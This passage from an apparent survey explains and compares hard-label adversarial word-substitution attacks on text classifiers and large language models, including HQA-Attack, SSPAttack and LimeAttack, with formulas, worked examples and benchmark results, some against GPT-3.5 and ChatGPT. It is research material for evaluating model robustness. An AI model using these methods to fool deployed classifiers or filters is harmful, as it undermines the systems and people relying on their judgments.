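| MNLI, mismatched | 0.518, 13.6% | 0.541, 12.5% | 0.651, 11.5% |

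On the entailment dataset SNLI, SSPAttack raised similarity from 0.376 to 0.540 while changing almost as many words as TextHoaxer. In an eight-word hypothesis, an attack can seldom restore more than one or two original words, so most of the gain must come from choosing better synonyms or positions.

The paper gives no query budget for these results. On the five classification datasets, HLBB's scores are very close to its scores in the PAT paper after 1,905 to 10,431 queries, so the attacks probably used well over 1,000 queries. If the conditions were similar, SSPAttack did about as well as PAT. SSPAttack's similarity was higher on all five datasets, by 0.045 on MR but by only 0.002 on IMDB, and PAT changed slightly fewer words on all five.

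### How HQA-Attack restores words

HQA-Attack, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2023, keeps SSPAttack's cycle but changes how it restores words and chooses synonyms. It ranks the possible restorations again after each one, whereas earlier attacks rank them once and work down the list. Liu and colleagues object to a single ranking because each restoration changes the text, and therefore how much similarity the remaining restorations would add.

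Let $x'(w_i)$ be the current adversarial text with its $i$-th word restored to the original $w_i$. The attack restores the word

$$w_* = \arg\max_{w_i} \; \mathrm{Sim}\big(x, x'(w_i)\big) \cdot C\big(x'(w_i)\big), \qquad C(x') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x') \neq f(x), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In practice, it first ranks the possible restorations by similarity. It then queries the model on each one, starting from the top, until it finds a restoration that leaves the label wrong. It applies that restoration and ranks the rest again. The step ends when restoring any single remaining word would make the label correct.

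HQA-Attack differs from HLBB in a second way, which the paper does not emphasise. HLBB stops at the first restoration that brings back the correct label, while HQA-Attack continues past such failures.

These improvements can be expensive. If $m$ words are changed and the only possible restoration is always the last one tried, the step takes

$$m + (m-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{m(m+1)}{2}$$

queries, compared with at most $2m$ for HLBB. In the worst case, the cost therefore grows with the square of the text's length. The random start changed 31% of the words in IMDB reviews, or about 67 words in an average one, which would allow up to 2,278 queries. HQA-Attack avoids most of this cost by running the cheaper HLBB step once before its first cycle. If that leaves 13 changed words, as it did in HLBB's own tests, the limit falls to 91.

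In the invented film review, five words were changed after the random start, and three of them could be restored. HLBB's step took eight queries. HQA-Attack would take five if the restorable words were at the top of its ranking and 11 if they were at the bottom, because it would then test "wonderful" and "smiling", which can't be restored, again in every round. Most of these repeated tests are probably wasted, because if restoring a word brings back the correct label while many other words are changed, it will usually do so again when fewer are changed.

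### How HQA-Attack chooses substitutes

After restoring words, HQA-Attack draws a random order for the positions that still hold substitutes. A position's chance of coming first is proportional to $1 + \cos(v_{w_i}, v_{w'_i})$, so substitutes close to the original word tend to come early, whereas SSPAttack tends to put distant ones first. For example, if two substitutes have cosines of 0.8 and 0.5 with their original words, and all vectors have length 1, the closer substitute would come first 55% of the time in HQA-Attack and 35% of the time in SSPAttack. Neither paper explains its choice or tests the opposite one.

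For each position in turn, the attack does the following:

1. **Pick a transition word.** It samples $r = 5$ synonyms of the original word and tries each in the text. Of those that keep the label wrong, it takes the one that makes the whole text most similar to the original. This is the transition word $\bar{w}_i$, which has the same role as SSPAttack's anchor.
2. **Estimate a direction.** It samples $k = 5$ synonyms of the transition word and computes the similarity $s_j$ of the text with each of them in place. If $\bar{s}$ is the similarity with the transition word, the direction is

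$$u = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \big(v_j - v_{\bar{w}_i}\big), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{s_j - \bar{s}}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} |s_l - \bar{s}|}.$$

3. **Choose a synonym.** From the original word's synonym set, it takes the word $\tilde{w}_i$ for which $v_{\tilde{w}_i} - v_{\bar{w}_i}$ has the highest cosine with $u$, provided that the text still fools the model.

The direction $u$ shifts towards synonyms that raise similarity and away from those that lower it. LeapAttack builds its direction in much the same way, but from labels, so it needs one query per sample, whereas HQA-Attack's second step needs none.

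Like SSPAttack, HQA-Attack then rebuilds the text from the original, inserting the new substitutes until the model mislabels it. The substitutes may not work together, because the attack tested each one in the old text. If the rebuilt text doesn't fool the model, HQA-Attack puts the old substitutes back one by one until the model mislabels the text. SSPAttack's printed algorithm lacks this step, so a cycle can end with a text that the model labels correctly.

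The same example shows how the direction works. Suppose "sniggering" is the transition word and gives the review a similarity of 0.80. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the attack samples only three synonyms of "sniggering".

| Synonym | Position relative to "sniggering" | Similarity of the text | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grinning | (6, 0) | 0.86 | +0.06 | 0.6 |
| sneering | (−3, 0) | 0.78 | −0.02 | −0.2 |
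| simpering | (1, −3) | 0.78 | −0.02 | −0.2 |

The direction is

$$u = 0.6 \times (6, 0) - 0.2 \times (-3, 0) - 0.2 \times (1, -3) = (4.0, \, 0.6).$$

"Grinning" fits it best, with a cosine of 0.989, but brings back the positive label. "Beaming" is next, at 0.985, and keeps the label negative, so HQA-Attack finds "beaming", which SSPAttack's filter excluded.

Liu and colleagues write that the transition word means the attack doesn't have to go through the whole synonym set. But by their own analysis of query counts, the last step may query every synonym in the set until one works. With 50 synonyms, one position could take 55 queries, slightly more than the 51 an HLBB mutation takes.

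Estimating a direction to improve similarity is also odd, since the attacker can compute similarity exactly. The attacker could score the text with each of the 50 synonyms and query them from the most similar down, without any word vectors. The paper doesn't test this method, which would need more computation because USE is slow. It could also need more queries if the closest synonyms seldom keep the label wrong, as the PAT experiments suggest.

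### Results at 1,000 queries

Liu and colleagues compared HQA-Attack with HLBB, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack at 1,000 queries per text, but not with SSPAttack. HQA-Attack had the highest similarity and changed the fewest words in all 18 combinations. These are the results on BERT:

| Dataset | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.673, 11.9% | 0.616, 14.6% | 0.742, 11.1% |
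| AG News | 0.632, 15.8% | 0.626, 16.1% | 0.738, 11.0% |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.702, 6.8% | 0.667, 7.4% | 0.764, 5.6% |
| Yelp | 0.738, 9.6% | 0.727, 9.9% | 0.819, 6.8% |
| IMDB | 0.847, 5.2% | 0.840, 5.0% | 0.892, 3.6% |
| SNLI | 0.387, 16.6% | 0.350, 19.9% | 0.542, 16.0% |
| MNLI, matched | 0.529, 12.7% | 0.491, 15.7% | 0.647, 12.1% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.544, 12.5% | 0.502, 15.1% | 0.654, 11.5% |

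On AG News, HQA-Attack changed about two fewer words per story than TextHoaxer, and its similarity was 0.106 higher. On MR, it changed only a sixth of a word less per review, but its similarity was still 0.069 higher. As with SSPAttack, similarity rose most on the entailment datasets, where the number of changed words also barely differed.

The figures for HLBB and TextHoaxer on BERT match those in the TextHoaxer paper on every dataset, so Liu and colleagues probably copied them. At least one figure seems to be a mistake, because on IMDB the paper gives identical results for WordCNN and WordLSTM, both for HLBB and for TextHoaxer.

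The results were similar on two later transformer models, T5 and DeBERTa, with one exception. On Yahoo Answers, HQA-Attack had higher similarity than TextHoaxer but changed a larger share of the words (10.4% versus 7.7% on T5, and 10.1% versus 9.4% on DeBERTa).

Three defences made BERT harder to fool on AG News. The random start reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 2.8%, and that of the defended versions to between 12.6% and 21.7%. But the defences had little effect on the quality of the successful adversarial texts. Against the defended versions, HQA-Attack changed about 10% of the words, with similarities of 0.727 to 0.760, compared with 11.0% and 0.738 for the undefended model.

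HQA-Attack is not sensitive to its settings. On WordLSTM, varying $r$ from 3 to 9 changed similarity by at most 0.004 on any dataset, and raising $k$ from 5 to 15 changed it by at most 0.003. The paper's main WordLSTM results may come from $r = 3$ rather than the stated $r = 5$, since they match the $r = 3$ results almost exactly on four of the five datasets. Synonyms suggested by BERT also worked about as well as those from counter-fitted vectors. On Yelp with WordCNN, for example, similarity was 0.879 with BERT and 0.878 with the vectors.

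### Where HQA-Attack's lead comes from

Liu and colleagues also ran HQA-Attack on WordCNN with one part removed at a time. One version doesn't restore original words. Another restores them but then picks each synonym at random from those that keep the label wrong, instead of making a guided choice. The table compares these versions with the WordCNN results for TextHoaxer from the same paper.

| Dataset | TextHoaxer | HQA-Attack without restoring | HQA-Attack with random choice | Full HQA-Attack |
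|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.686, 12.1% | 0.744, 12.6% | 0.742, 11.7% | 0.751, 11.2% |
| AG News | 0.739, 12.7% | 0.802, 16.5% | 0.793, 11.3% | 0.827, 8.8% |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.748, 7.7% | 0.731, 16.0% | 0.797, 7.4% | 0.824, 6.1% |
| Yelp | 0.813, 8.5% | 0.716, 19.3% | 0.852, 7.9% | 0.878, 6.3% |
| IMDB | 0.888, 4.2% | 0.729, 17.2% | 0.922, 3.9% | 0.931, 3.3% |

With random choice, HQA-Attack still beat TextHoaxer on both measures on every dataset. On AG News, the random version's similarity was 0.054 higher than TextHoaxer's, about 61% of the full attack's lead of 0.088. The share was between 60% and 86% on the other datasets. Most of HQA-Attack's lead in similarity therefore does not come from the transition words and estimated directions that make up most of its description.

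The guided choice seems to matter more for the number of changed words. On AG News, the full attack changed 3.9 percentage points fewer words than TextHoaxer, while the random version changed only 1.4 points fewer. On every dataset, the random version's lead over TextHoaxer was less than half the full attack's. However, the paper describes the random version as leaving out the whole optimisation step. That step also restores more words by rebuilding the text from the original, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from better directions.

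Restoring original words matters most in long texts. Without this step, HQA-Attack changed about 37 words in an average IMDB review instead of seven, and similarity fell from 0.931 to 0.729. On MR and AG News, HQA-Attack without this step still had higher similarity than TextHoaxer, though it changed more words.

The restoring step cannot explain the whole lead either. Liu and colleagues put it into LeapAttack in place of LeapAttack's own and tested the result on WordCNN:

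| Dataset | LeapAttack | LeapAttack with HQA-Attack's restoring |
|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.632, 14.0% | 0.653, 13.8% |
| AG News | 0.720, 12.8% | 0.748, 12.0% |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.743, 7.8% | 0.746, 7.6% |
| Yelp | 0.801, 8.8% | 0.815, 8.1% |
| IMDB | 0.897, 3.9% | 0.908, 3.8% |

The gains in similarity range from 0.003 to 0.028, which still leaves LeapAttack behind HQA-Attack with random choice on every dataset.

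A likely reason is that choosing synonyms at random uses fewer queries. LeapAttack always uses five queries per word for its estimate, while random choice needs only enough queries to find a synonym that works. The saved queries allow more cycles, and each cycle is another chance to restore a word or find a text with higher similarity. TextLeak's results also support this explanation. But no one has run LeapAttack or TextHoaxer with HQA-Attack's complete cycle and changed only the choice of synonym, so it remains a guess.

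Random choice lowered similarity on AG News with WordCNN by 0.084 in LeapAttack, compared with 0.034 in HQA-Attack. LeapAttack ran to convergence in that test, so saving queries mattered less.

### Later comparisons

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared SSPAttack and HQA-Attack in *Efficient hard-label adversarial attacks against natural language processing models*. With 2,000 queries per text, HQA-Attack produced texts more similar to the originals and changed fewer words in all 12 combinations of four classification datasets and three models, and on all three entailment test sets. On AG News with BERT, HQA-Attack reached a similarity of 0.903 and changed 9.9% of the words, compared with 0.873 and 12.2% for SSPAttack.

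This is better evidence than a comparison of the two original papers, whose results on BERT look about equal. The 2026 similarity scores can't be compared with the earlier ones, because every attack scored much higher. On AG News, HLBB scored 0.841 in 2026 while changing 15.9% of the words, but 0.605 in the HQA-Attack paper while changing 17.8%.

HQA-Attack's advantage seems to depend on having enough queries. At 100 queries, SSPAttack changed fewer words on AG News and Yahoo Answers. In a test on 100 short film-review sentences, with 350 queries for each sentence, SSPAttack fooled GPT-3.5 on 80 and HQA-Attack fooled it on 72. Each attack fooled a version of Claude on 51.

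Qiu and colleagues also propose an attack that borrows HQA-Attack's restoring step. When they removed that step on SST-2 with BERT, the share of words changed rose from 10.5% to 11.2%, similarity fell from 0.897 to 0.883, and the average number of queries rose from 302 to 344. Restoring words can therefore reduce the total number of queries even though it uses some itself, probably because it leaves fewer words for the later steps to work on. At 2,000 queries, the full attack changed an average of 8.6% of words on the classification datasets, which is only slightly better than HQA-Attack's 9.3%.

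HQA-Attack does worse in the tests by Guo and colleagues, who use smaller query budgets and count every query, including those for the random start. Each cell gives the similarity and the share of words changed in the inputs to BERT.

| Dataset | Queries | TextHoaxer | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 0.794, 21.6% | 0.761, 25.2% |
| MR | 150 | 0.853, 15.8% | 0.874, 14.4% |
| AG News | 100 | 0.788, 25.4% | 0.718, 33.7% |
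| AG News | 300 | 0.842, 17.7% | 0.865, 14.9% |
| Yelp | 200 | 0.858, 17.2% | 0.794, 23.7% |
| Yelp | 600 | 0.910, 11.3% | 0.900, 12.9% |
| IMDB | 400 | 0.903, 14.1% | 0.864, 17.9% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 0.945, 8.8% | 0.929, 10.1% |

With enough queries, HQA-Attack overtook TextHoaxer on the two datasets of short texts, but never on Yelp or IMDB. This contradicts the HQA-Attack paper, where HQA-Attack led at every budget from 100 to 1,000 queries. HQA-Attack may complete only a few cycles on long texts, because they have more changed words to restore and improve, and it uses many queries on each word.

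On IMDB, HQA-Attack changed 10.1% of the words at 1,000 queries, compared with 3.6% in its own paper. The stricter counting explains little of this gap, because the random start probably takes fewer than 100 queries on an average review. TextHoaxer's figure also rose, from 5.2% to 8.8%, so some other difference between the two test set-ups must have made the task harder for both attacks.

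## LimeAttack: ranking words before changing them (2023)

LimeAttack, which Zhu and colleagues posted in August 2023 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, starts from the original text, estimates which words the label depends on, and replaces those words until the label changes. HLBB and most of its successors instead start from a heavily altered text and work back towards the original. Soft-label attacks such as TextFooler follow the same steps as LimeAttack, and Zhu and colleagues hoped to make those methods usable with labels alone. They describe the existing hard-label attacks as starting from an altered text, although Saxena's TextDecepter had already started from the original in 2020.

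### Ranking words with LIME

Deleting one word at a time, as TextFooler does, gives a hard-label attacker very little information because the label seldom changes. LimeAttack hides several words at once, which changes the label more often, and then uses regression to estimate how much each word contributed to the label.

The technique is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016 to explain single predictions of any classifier. It approximates the classifier with a simple linear model that only has to be accurate for slightly altered versions of one text. LimeAttack uses it as follows:

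1. **Mask words.** The attack makes copies of the text with random subsets of words hidden, one copy for each word in the text. The preprint deletes these words, while the AAAI version replaces them with a mask symbol.
2. **Record the labels.** It sends each copy to the target model and sets $y_j = 1$ if copy $j$ keeps the original label and $y_j = 0$ if it doesn't.
3. **Fit a linear model.** It looks for coefficients that predict these answers from the words still present.

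If $z_i$ is 1 when word $i$ is present and 0 when it is hidden, the linear model is

$$g(z) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta_i z_i,$$

and the attack chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \pi_j \big(y_j - g(z^{(j)})\big)^2 + \Omega(\theta), \qquad \pi_j = \exp\big(-d_j^2 / \sigma^2\big).$$

The coefficient $\theta_i$ is the importance of word $i$. The penalty $\Omega$ counts the nonzero coefficients, and is necessary because $n$ answers are too few to determine $n + 1$ coefficients.

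The weights $\pi_j$ are meant to make copies closer to the original count for more, but the printed settings make them nearly equal. Zhu and colleagues use cosine similarity for $d_j$, which lies between 0 and 1 here, and set $\sigma = 25$, so every weight falls between 0.998 and 1. Similarity also rises as a copy gets closer to the original, so the formula gives distant copies slightly more weight. LIME's public software multiplies its distances by 100 before applying the same $\sigma$, and LimeAttack's code may do this too.

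### A five-word example

Suppose a classifier labels a review "positive" if it contains "wonderful", or both "decent" and "actors", and "negative" otherwise. It therefore labels "Decent film with wonderful actors" positive.

Deleting one word at a time doesn't show which words matter most, because all five queries return "positive". The other two words keep the label positive when "wonderful" is deleted, and "wonderful" keeps it positive when any other word is deleted.

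LimeAttack would send five masked copies, but this example uses seven plus the original so that each word can appear in exactly four of the eight texts, which makes the arithmetic easier.

| Words present | Label | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| decent, film, with, wonderful, actors | positive | 1 |
| decent, film, wonderful | positive | 1 |
| with, wonderful, actors | positive | 1 |
| wonderful | positive | 1 |
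| decent, actors | positive | 1 |
| decent, with | negative | 0 |
| film, actors | negative | 0 |
| film, with | negative | 0 |

With equal weights, no penalty and this balanced set of texts, each coefficient is the average of $y$ when the word is present minus the average when it is hidden:

| Word | Average when present | Average when hidden | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 4/4 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
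| decent | 3/4 | 2/4 | 0.25 |
| actors | 3/4 | 2/4 | 0.25 |
| film | 2/4 | 3/4 | −0.25 |
| with | 2/4 | 3/4 | −0.25 |

The attack therefore tries "wonderful" first. The classifier ignores "film" and "with", so their negative coefficients are errors from fitting a linear model to a few texts. The linear model also can't represent that "decent" and "actors" matter only together. Liang and colleagues criticize LimeAttack for this, because flipping a label often takes a combination of changes. Zhu and colleagues report that more complex methods, including decision trees, ranked words no better when queries were scarce.

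### When every masked copy keeps its label

If all the copies keep the original label, every $y_j$ is 1. The best fit then sets $\theta_0 = 1$ and every other coefficient to zero, so all the words tie and the attack has wasted its ranking queries.

Zhu and colleagues give no rule for this case and don't report how often it happens. As described, the attack would replace words in whatever order the sorting leaves them. The case may be common for news stories. If labels changed as rarely as they did when Wang, Xiong and He hid 40% of the words, the 43 copies of an average story would contain about four label changes at most, and many stories would probably have none.

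Liang and colleagues handle the problem by skipping some texts. Their attack also masks random words at the start, and it skips the text if the label almost always stays the same. In a test with 300 queries, removing this check lowered the success rate on MR from 49.8% to 47.9%, which they attribute to wasted queries. This explanation is puzzling if every text has its own query budget, because queries saved on one text then can't be used on another.

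### Choosing replacements by beam search

After ranking the words, LimeAttack leaves out very common ones and works down the list. It replaces the top word with each of up to 50 synonyms and queries the model with each new text. If the model misclassifies any of these texts, the attack returns the one most similar to the original.

When the candidate texts all get the same label, LimeAttack can't use the labels to decide which ones to develop further. It uses a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each step instead of only one. LimeAttack sets this number at 10 and fills a third of the places with the texts most similar to the original, a third with the least similar and a third with a random choice from the rest. Since it rounds each third down, it actually keeps nine. It then replaces the next word on the list in all of them.

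The mixture includes the least similar texts because a larger change in meaning is more likely to change the classifier's prediction. When Zhu and colleagues tested the selection rule on MR with BERT and 1,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 39.3% of the original texts using the mixture. Keeping only the most similar texts gave 35.8%, choosing at random gave 32.1%, and keeping only the least similar gave 31.5%.

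With full synonym sets, the search takes up to 50 queries for the first word and up to 450 for the second. On a 20-word review, a budget of 100 queries covers 20 masked copies for the ranking, all the synonyms of the first word, and 30 of the 450 texts for the second. Zhu and colleagues say that dividing queries between ranking and searching is a difficulty to solve, but their only rule is to use one masked copy per word. An average Yahoo Answers text has about 150 words, so the ranking alone could exceed the budget.

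### Results with 100 queries

Zhu and colleagues attacked WordCNN, WordLSTM and BERT on four classification datasets, and BERT on the three entailment test sets. They used 1,000 texts from each and averaged five runs. An attack counted as successful only if it changed less than 10% of the words. These are the success rates on BERT, in percent:

| Dataset | HLBB | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | TextHacker | LimeAttack |
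|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 26.6 | 27.0 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 29.2 |
| SST-2 | 23.0 | 24.9 | 26.1 | 25.4 | 27.8 |
| AG News | 12.7 | 9.8 | 13.7 | 12.9 | 14.6 |
| Yahoo Answers | 36.3 | 32.7 | 34.1 | 31.3 | 37.4 |
| SNLI | 24.9 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 22.8 | 29.1 |
| MNLI, matched | 41.9 | 40.9 | 49.1 | 38.2 | 49.7 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 47.8 | 45.6 | 56.0 | 44.3 | 56.3 |

LimeAttack had the highest success rate in all 15 tests, including those on WordCNN and WordLSTM, but its lead over the next best attack was only 0.3 to 2.8 points. The preprint includes significance tests for the 12 classification results, and in seven of these the lead was not significant at the 5% level.

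LimeAttack also changed about as many words as its rivals. On MR with BERT, it changed 5.9% of words, compared with 5.4% to 5.6% for HLBB, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack. The 10% limit largely explains why these figures are so close, because it allows only one changed word in an average MR review. On SNLI, LimeAttack still had the highest success rate against versions of BERT trained to resist word substitutions, but its rate fell from 29.1% to 24.5% with one defence and to 15.8% with another.

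The preprint also compares LimeAttack with soft-label attacks, keeping the 10% limit but not the query limit. LimeAttack beat TextFooler in four of seven tests, tied in one and lost in two. An attack that uses only labels can therefore match one that uses confidence scores, but it needs far more queries. On MR with BERT, LimeAttack succeeded on 47.6% of the texts with an average of 821 queries, and TextFooler succeeded on 46.5% with an average of 51.

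### What the ranking adds

To test the ranking, Zhu and colleagues replaced it with a random word order, again on BERT with 1,000 queries. The success rate fell from 39.3% to 30.0% on MR and from 36.5% to 32.1% on SST-2. They describe the second drop as 6%, but it is 4.4 points. Average queries barely changed on MR, so the better order saved about as many queries as the ranking used.

This is good evidence that masked copies contain useful information, but only at ten times the main budget of 100 queries. At 100 queries, ranking uses a fifth of the budget on an average MR review and over two-fifths on an average news story. A random order would leave all 100 queries for trying synonyms, and the paper doesn't test whether ranking still works better at that budget.

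LIME's advantage also seems specific to the hard-label setting. A soft-label attack on MR that ranked words with LIME, rather than by deleting them one at a time, was about as successful but changed slightly more words (17.4% instead of 16.3% on BERT).

### Tests on language models

Zhu and colleagues also ran LimeAttack on five larger models that labeled MR reviews without any training for the task. They used 100 reviews and 100 queries for each.

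| Model | Original accuracy | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-L | 87% | 42% | 5.2% |
| DeBERTa-L | 79% | 52% | 5.8% |
| T5-L | 93% | 28% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 82% | 61% | 4.8% |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 92% | 25% | 5.6% |

The two most accurate models were also the hardest to fool. To compare LimeAttack with other attacks, which the table doesn't do, the researchers sent ChatGPT 20 texts from each attack, all altered to fool BERT. LimeAttack, LeapAttack and TextHacker each fooled ChatGPT with four texts (20%), and HLBB and TextHoaxer with two. These figures don't support the preprint's claim that LimeAttack has a higher success rate.

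### Working outward or inward

An outward attack adds changes one at a time, so if it succeeds, it has usually changed few words. If the queries run out before the label flips, it produces no adversarial text. An inward attack nearly always has an adversarial text after its random start, but it may run out of queries with many words still changed.

In 50-query tests by Guo and colleagues, TextFooler, which works outward from the original text, changed about half as many words as TextHoaxer. However, it succeeded against BERT on far fewer of the short reviews, even though it used confidence scores.

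Zhu and colleagues argue that a random start limits both the success rate and the quality of inward attacks. The claim about success rate is true mainly because they count an attack as a failure if it changes more than 10% of the words. An inward attack that flips the label but leaves a fifth of the words changed therefore counts as a failure, just like a LimeAttack run that never flips the label. Without the limit, inward attacks succeed so often because of the random start.

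More queries let an inward attack restore words and find closer synonyms. They let LimeAttack try more combinations, and its success rate on MR with BERT rose from 29.2% with 100 queries to 47.6% with no limit. The outward approach therefore suits an attacker who needs small changes and can accept failing on many texts.

### Finding important words without queries

VIWHard (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the queries that LimeAttack uses to rank words. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the attacker trains a program called a discriminator on a local model to recognise important words. This requires no queries to the target, so the attacker can use every allowed query to test replacements. A masked language model, which predicts hidden words from their context, generates the replacements, and a genetic algorithm searches among them.

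The attacker again needs a local model that relies on much the same words as the target, a requirement that label-only attacks were supposed to avoid. Without one, the discriminator will select the wrong words. Zang and colleagues had accepted a similar trade-off in 2020 with their substitute model.

Liang and colleagues tested VIWHard with 100 queries per text. Against BERT, it succeeded on 39.0% of Yahoo Answers texts and 8.2% of Yelp reviews, slightly more than LimeAttack, but it did worse than LimeAttack on MR, SST-2 and Amazon reviews. The results against WordLSTM followed the same pattern. VIWHard may do better on Yahoo Answers and Yelp because their texts are longer, and LIME needs more queries for every extra word.

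In successful attacks on BERT using Yelp reviews, VIWHard changed only 1.2% of the words, compared with 2.0% to 3.4% for HLBB, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and TextHacker. PivotAttack, the outward attack that Liang and colleagues propose, changed 1.0%, but even it fooled BERT on only 9.7% of the reviews.

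## How the rules for success change an attack's score

HLBB fooled BERT on 93.8% of AG News stories in the paper that introduced it, but on only 12.7% in the LimeAttack paper. Much of this gap comes from the rules for counting a success. Depending on the paper, besides fooling the classifier, an attack may have to leave most of the words unchanged, keep the meaning close enough to the original, or finish within a set number of queries.

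### The rules in each paper

These are the rules behind each paper's main results:

| Paper | Synonyms per word | Cap on changed words | Similarity threshold | Query budget | Texts per dataset | Runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maheshwary and colleagues (HLBB) | 50 | 25% | none stated | none stated | 1,000 | not stated |
| *TextHoaxer* | 50 | none stated | none stated | 1,000 | 1,000 | not stated |
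| Yu and colleagues (TextHacker) | 4 | under 25% | none stated | 2,000 (500 for entailment) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Liu and colleagues (HQA-Attack) | 50 | none stated | none stated | 1,000 | 1,000 | not stated |
| Zhu and colleagues (LimeAttack) | 50 | under 10% | none stated | 100 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Guo and colleagues (LBA) | not stated | none stated | none stated | 50 to 1,000, depending on the dataset | 500 | not stated |
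| Chen and colleagues (OASIS) | 50 | 10% | 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 |

The synonym count for OASIS is a guess, because its paper lists a setting of 50 without saying what that setting controls. The LeapAttack, PAT and SSPAttack papers also use 1,000 texts per dataset. The first two mostly let each attack run until it stops improving, and the SSPAttack paper gives no query budget.

Small differences in how a rule is worded can decide whether a text counts as a success. In the invented film review, the starting text had five of its 20 words changed, or exactly 25%. Maheshwary and colleagues would accept it because they reject only texts above 25%, while Yu and colleagues would reject it because they require less than 25%. The finished text had two changed words, or exactly 10%. Chen and colleagues would accept it if it were similar enough to the original, but Zhu and colleagues would reject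 it because they require less than 10%.

The papers may also divide by different totals when they calculate success rates. Chen and colleagues attack only the texts that the model already labels correctly. Zhu and colleagues' printed formula divides by all the texts in the dataset. Taken literally, it also counts a text as a success even if the model mislabelled it before the attack. WordCNN mislabels 26.3% of their Yahoo Answers texts, so this could inflate the success rates considerably. Zhu and colleagues may have removed the mislabelled texts first, but they don't say so.

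### HLBB on AG News in five papers

The same attack on the same dataset, always against a version of BERT, has received these scores:

| Source of the HLBB score | Success rate | Words changed | Changed words in a 43-word story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB paper | 93.8% | 12.2% | 5.2 |
| TextHacker paper | 54.7% | 13.4% | 5.8 |
| HQA-Attack paper | 97.0% | 17.8% | 7.6 |
| LimeAttack paper | 12.7% | 3.2% | 1.4 |
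| LBA paper, 300 queries | 87.7% | 29.0% | 12.5 |

The HLBB and HQA-Attack papers report after-attack accuracies of 5.8% and 2.8%, respectively. The success rates here are based on an assumed original accuracy of 94.2% for both. The HQA-Attack figures probably come from the TextHoaxer paper.

HLBB changed 17.8% of the words in the HQA-Attack paper, up from 12.2% in the original result. The query budget explains most of the rise, since HLBB had only 1,000 queries in the HQA-Attack paper. When HLBB ran to convergence on the same dataset in the PAT paper, it used 7,137 queries and changed 12.8% of the words.

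The success rate also rose, from 93.8% to 97.0%, probably because the rules were looser. There was no cap, and the random start seems to have been allowed to change more words. Liu and colleagues write that they use the same method as earlier attacks, but on AG News with WordCNN their random start changed 43% of the words on average, above HLBB's limit of 30%. The published figures don't separate the two effects.

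HLBB's success rate probably fell to 54.7% in the TextHacker paper mainly because the synonym sets were smaller. With four synonyms per word instead of 50, an attack has fewer ways to flip the label and may need to change more words, which makes it more likely to exceed the cap of about 25%. That cap is almost the same as in the HLBB paper, so it can't explain the fall by itself. The other hard-label attacks in the TextHacker paper also had low success rates on AG News, at 52.0% for TextHoaxer and 63.2% for TextHacker itself. No one has tested the synonym explanation by rerunning HLBB with only the number of synonyms changed.

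The search settings also affect the score. Yu and colleagues ran HLBB on IMDB with two population sizes and kept the other rules the same. It succeeded on 77.0% of the reviews with its usual population of 30 and on 65.3% with a population of four.

The LimeAttack paper's limits on word changes and queries help explain HLBB's score of 12.7%. The cap allows at most four changed words in a 43-word story. In its own paper, HLBB changed about five on average even after thousands of queries, so many of its original successes would fail under this cap. The budget of 100 queries is also very small for HLBB. If the random start replaces 13 words, it takes 13 queries, and restoring original words takes up to 26 more. That can leave only 61 queries, enough for about one full mutation.

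The cap also lowered HLBB's average share of changed words to 3.2%, because it excluded every text with 10% or more of its words changed. HLBB did not find better adversarial texts in this test.

In the LBA paper, the budget of 300 queries and the lack of a cap on the share of words changed can account for much of the 29.0% of words changed. The average altered story would exceed the cap in HLBB's own paper. The success rate is harder to explain. HLBB succeeded on 87.7% of the stories in the LBA paper and 97.0% in the HQA-Attack paper, though neither paper set a cap. The LBA paper's percentages fit 414 successes on 472 correctly labelled stories, so its BERT was about as accurate as the original one.

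More queries would probably not close this gap. The success rate was 78.0% with 100 queries, 86.0% with 200 and 87.7% with 300, so it was already levelling off. Guo and colleagues used a copy of BERT from TextAttack, a software library for testing such attacks, and chose their own 500 texts. Either choice could contribute to the gap, and so could the synonym sets.

IMDB gives a cleaner comparison, because the TextHoaxer and LBA papers both ran HLBB against BERT with 1,000 queries and no stated cap. The TextHoaxer paper reports that HLBB changed 5.6% of the words, while the LBA paper reports 18.8%. Yet the LBA paper also reports higher semantic similarity, 0.877 compared with 0.832. The two papers must therefore differ in more than their rules for success, and they probably compute similarity differently.

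### Why all attacks in a table can have the same success rate

In the HQA-Attack paper's main results, the after-attack accuracy for each combination of dataset and model is the same for HLBB, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack. For BERT on AG News, for example, it is 2.8%.

This happens because all four begin with the same random start, which alone decides whether they fool the model. Let $s(x)$ be 1 if the random start fools the model on text $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. With $N_c$ correctly labelled texts and no cap,

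$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_x s(x).$$

The finished adversarial text $x'$ doesn't appear in this formula, so a better search cannot raise the score. With a cap $c$ on the share of changed words, it becomes

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_x s(x) \, \mathbb{1}\big(\mathrm{Pert}(x, x') \le c\big).$$

When a paper caps the share of words an attack may change, the success rate depends partly on the quality of the search, because an attack that restores more original words gets more texts under the cap. This is how HLBB's population size could affect its success rate in the TextHacker paper. Without a cap, the quality of the search shows only in the similarity and the share of words changed.

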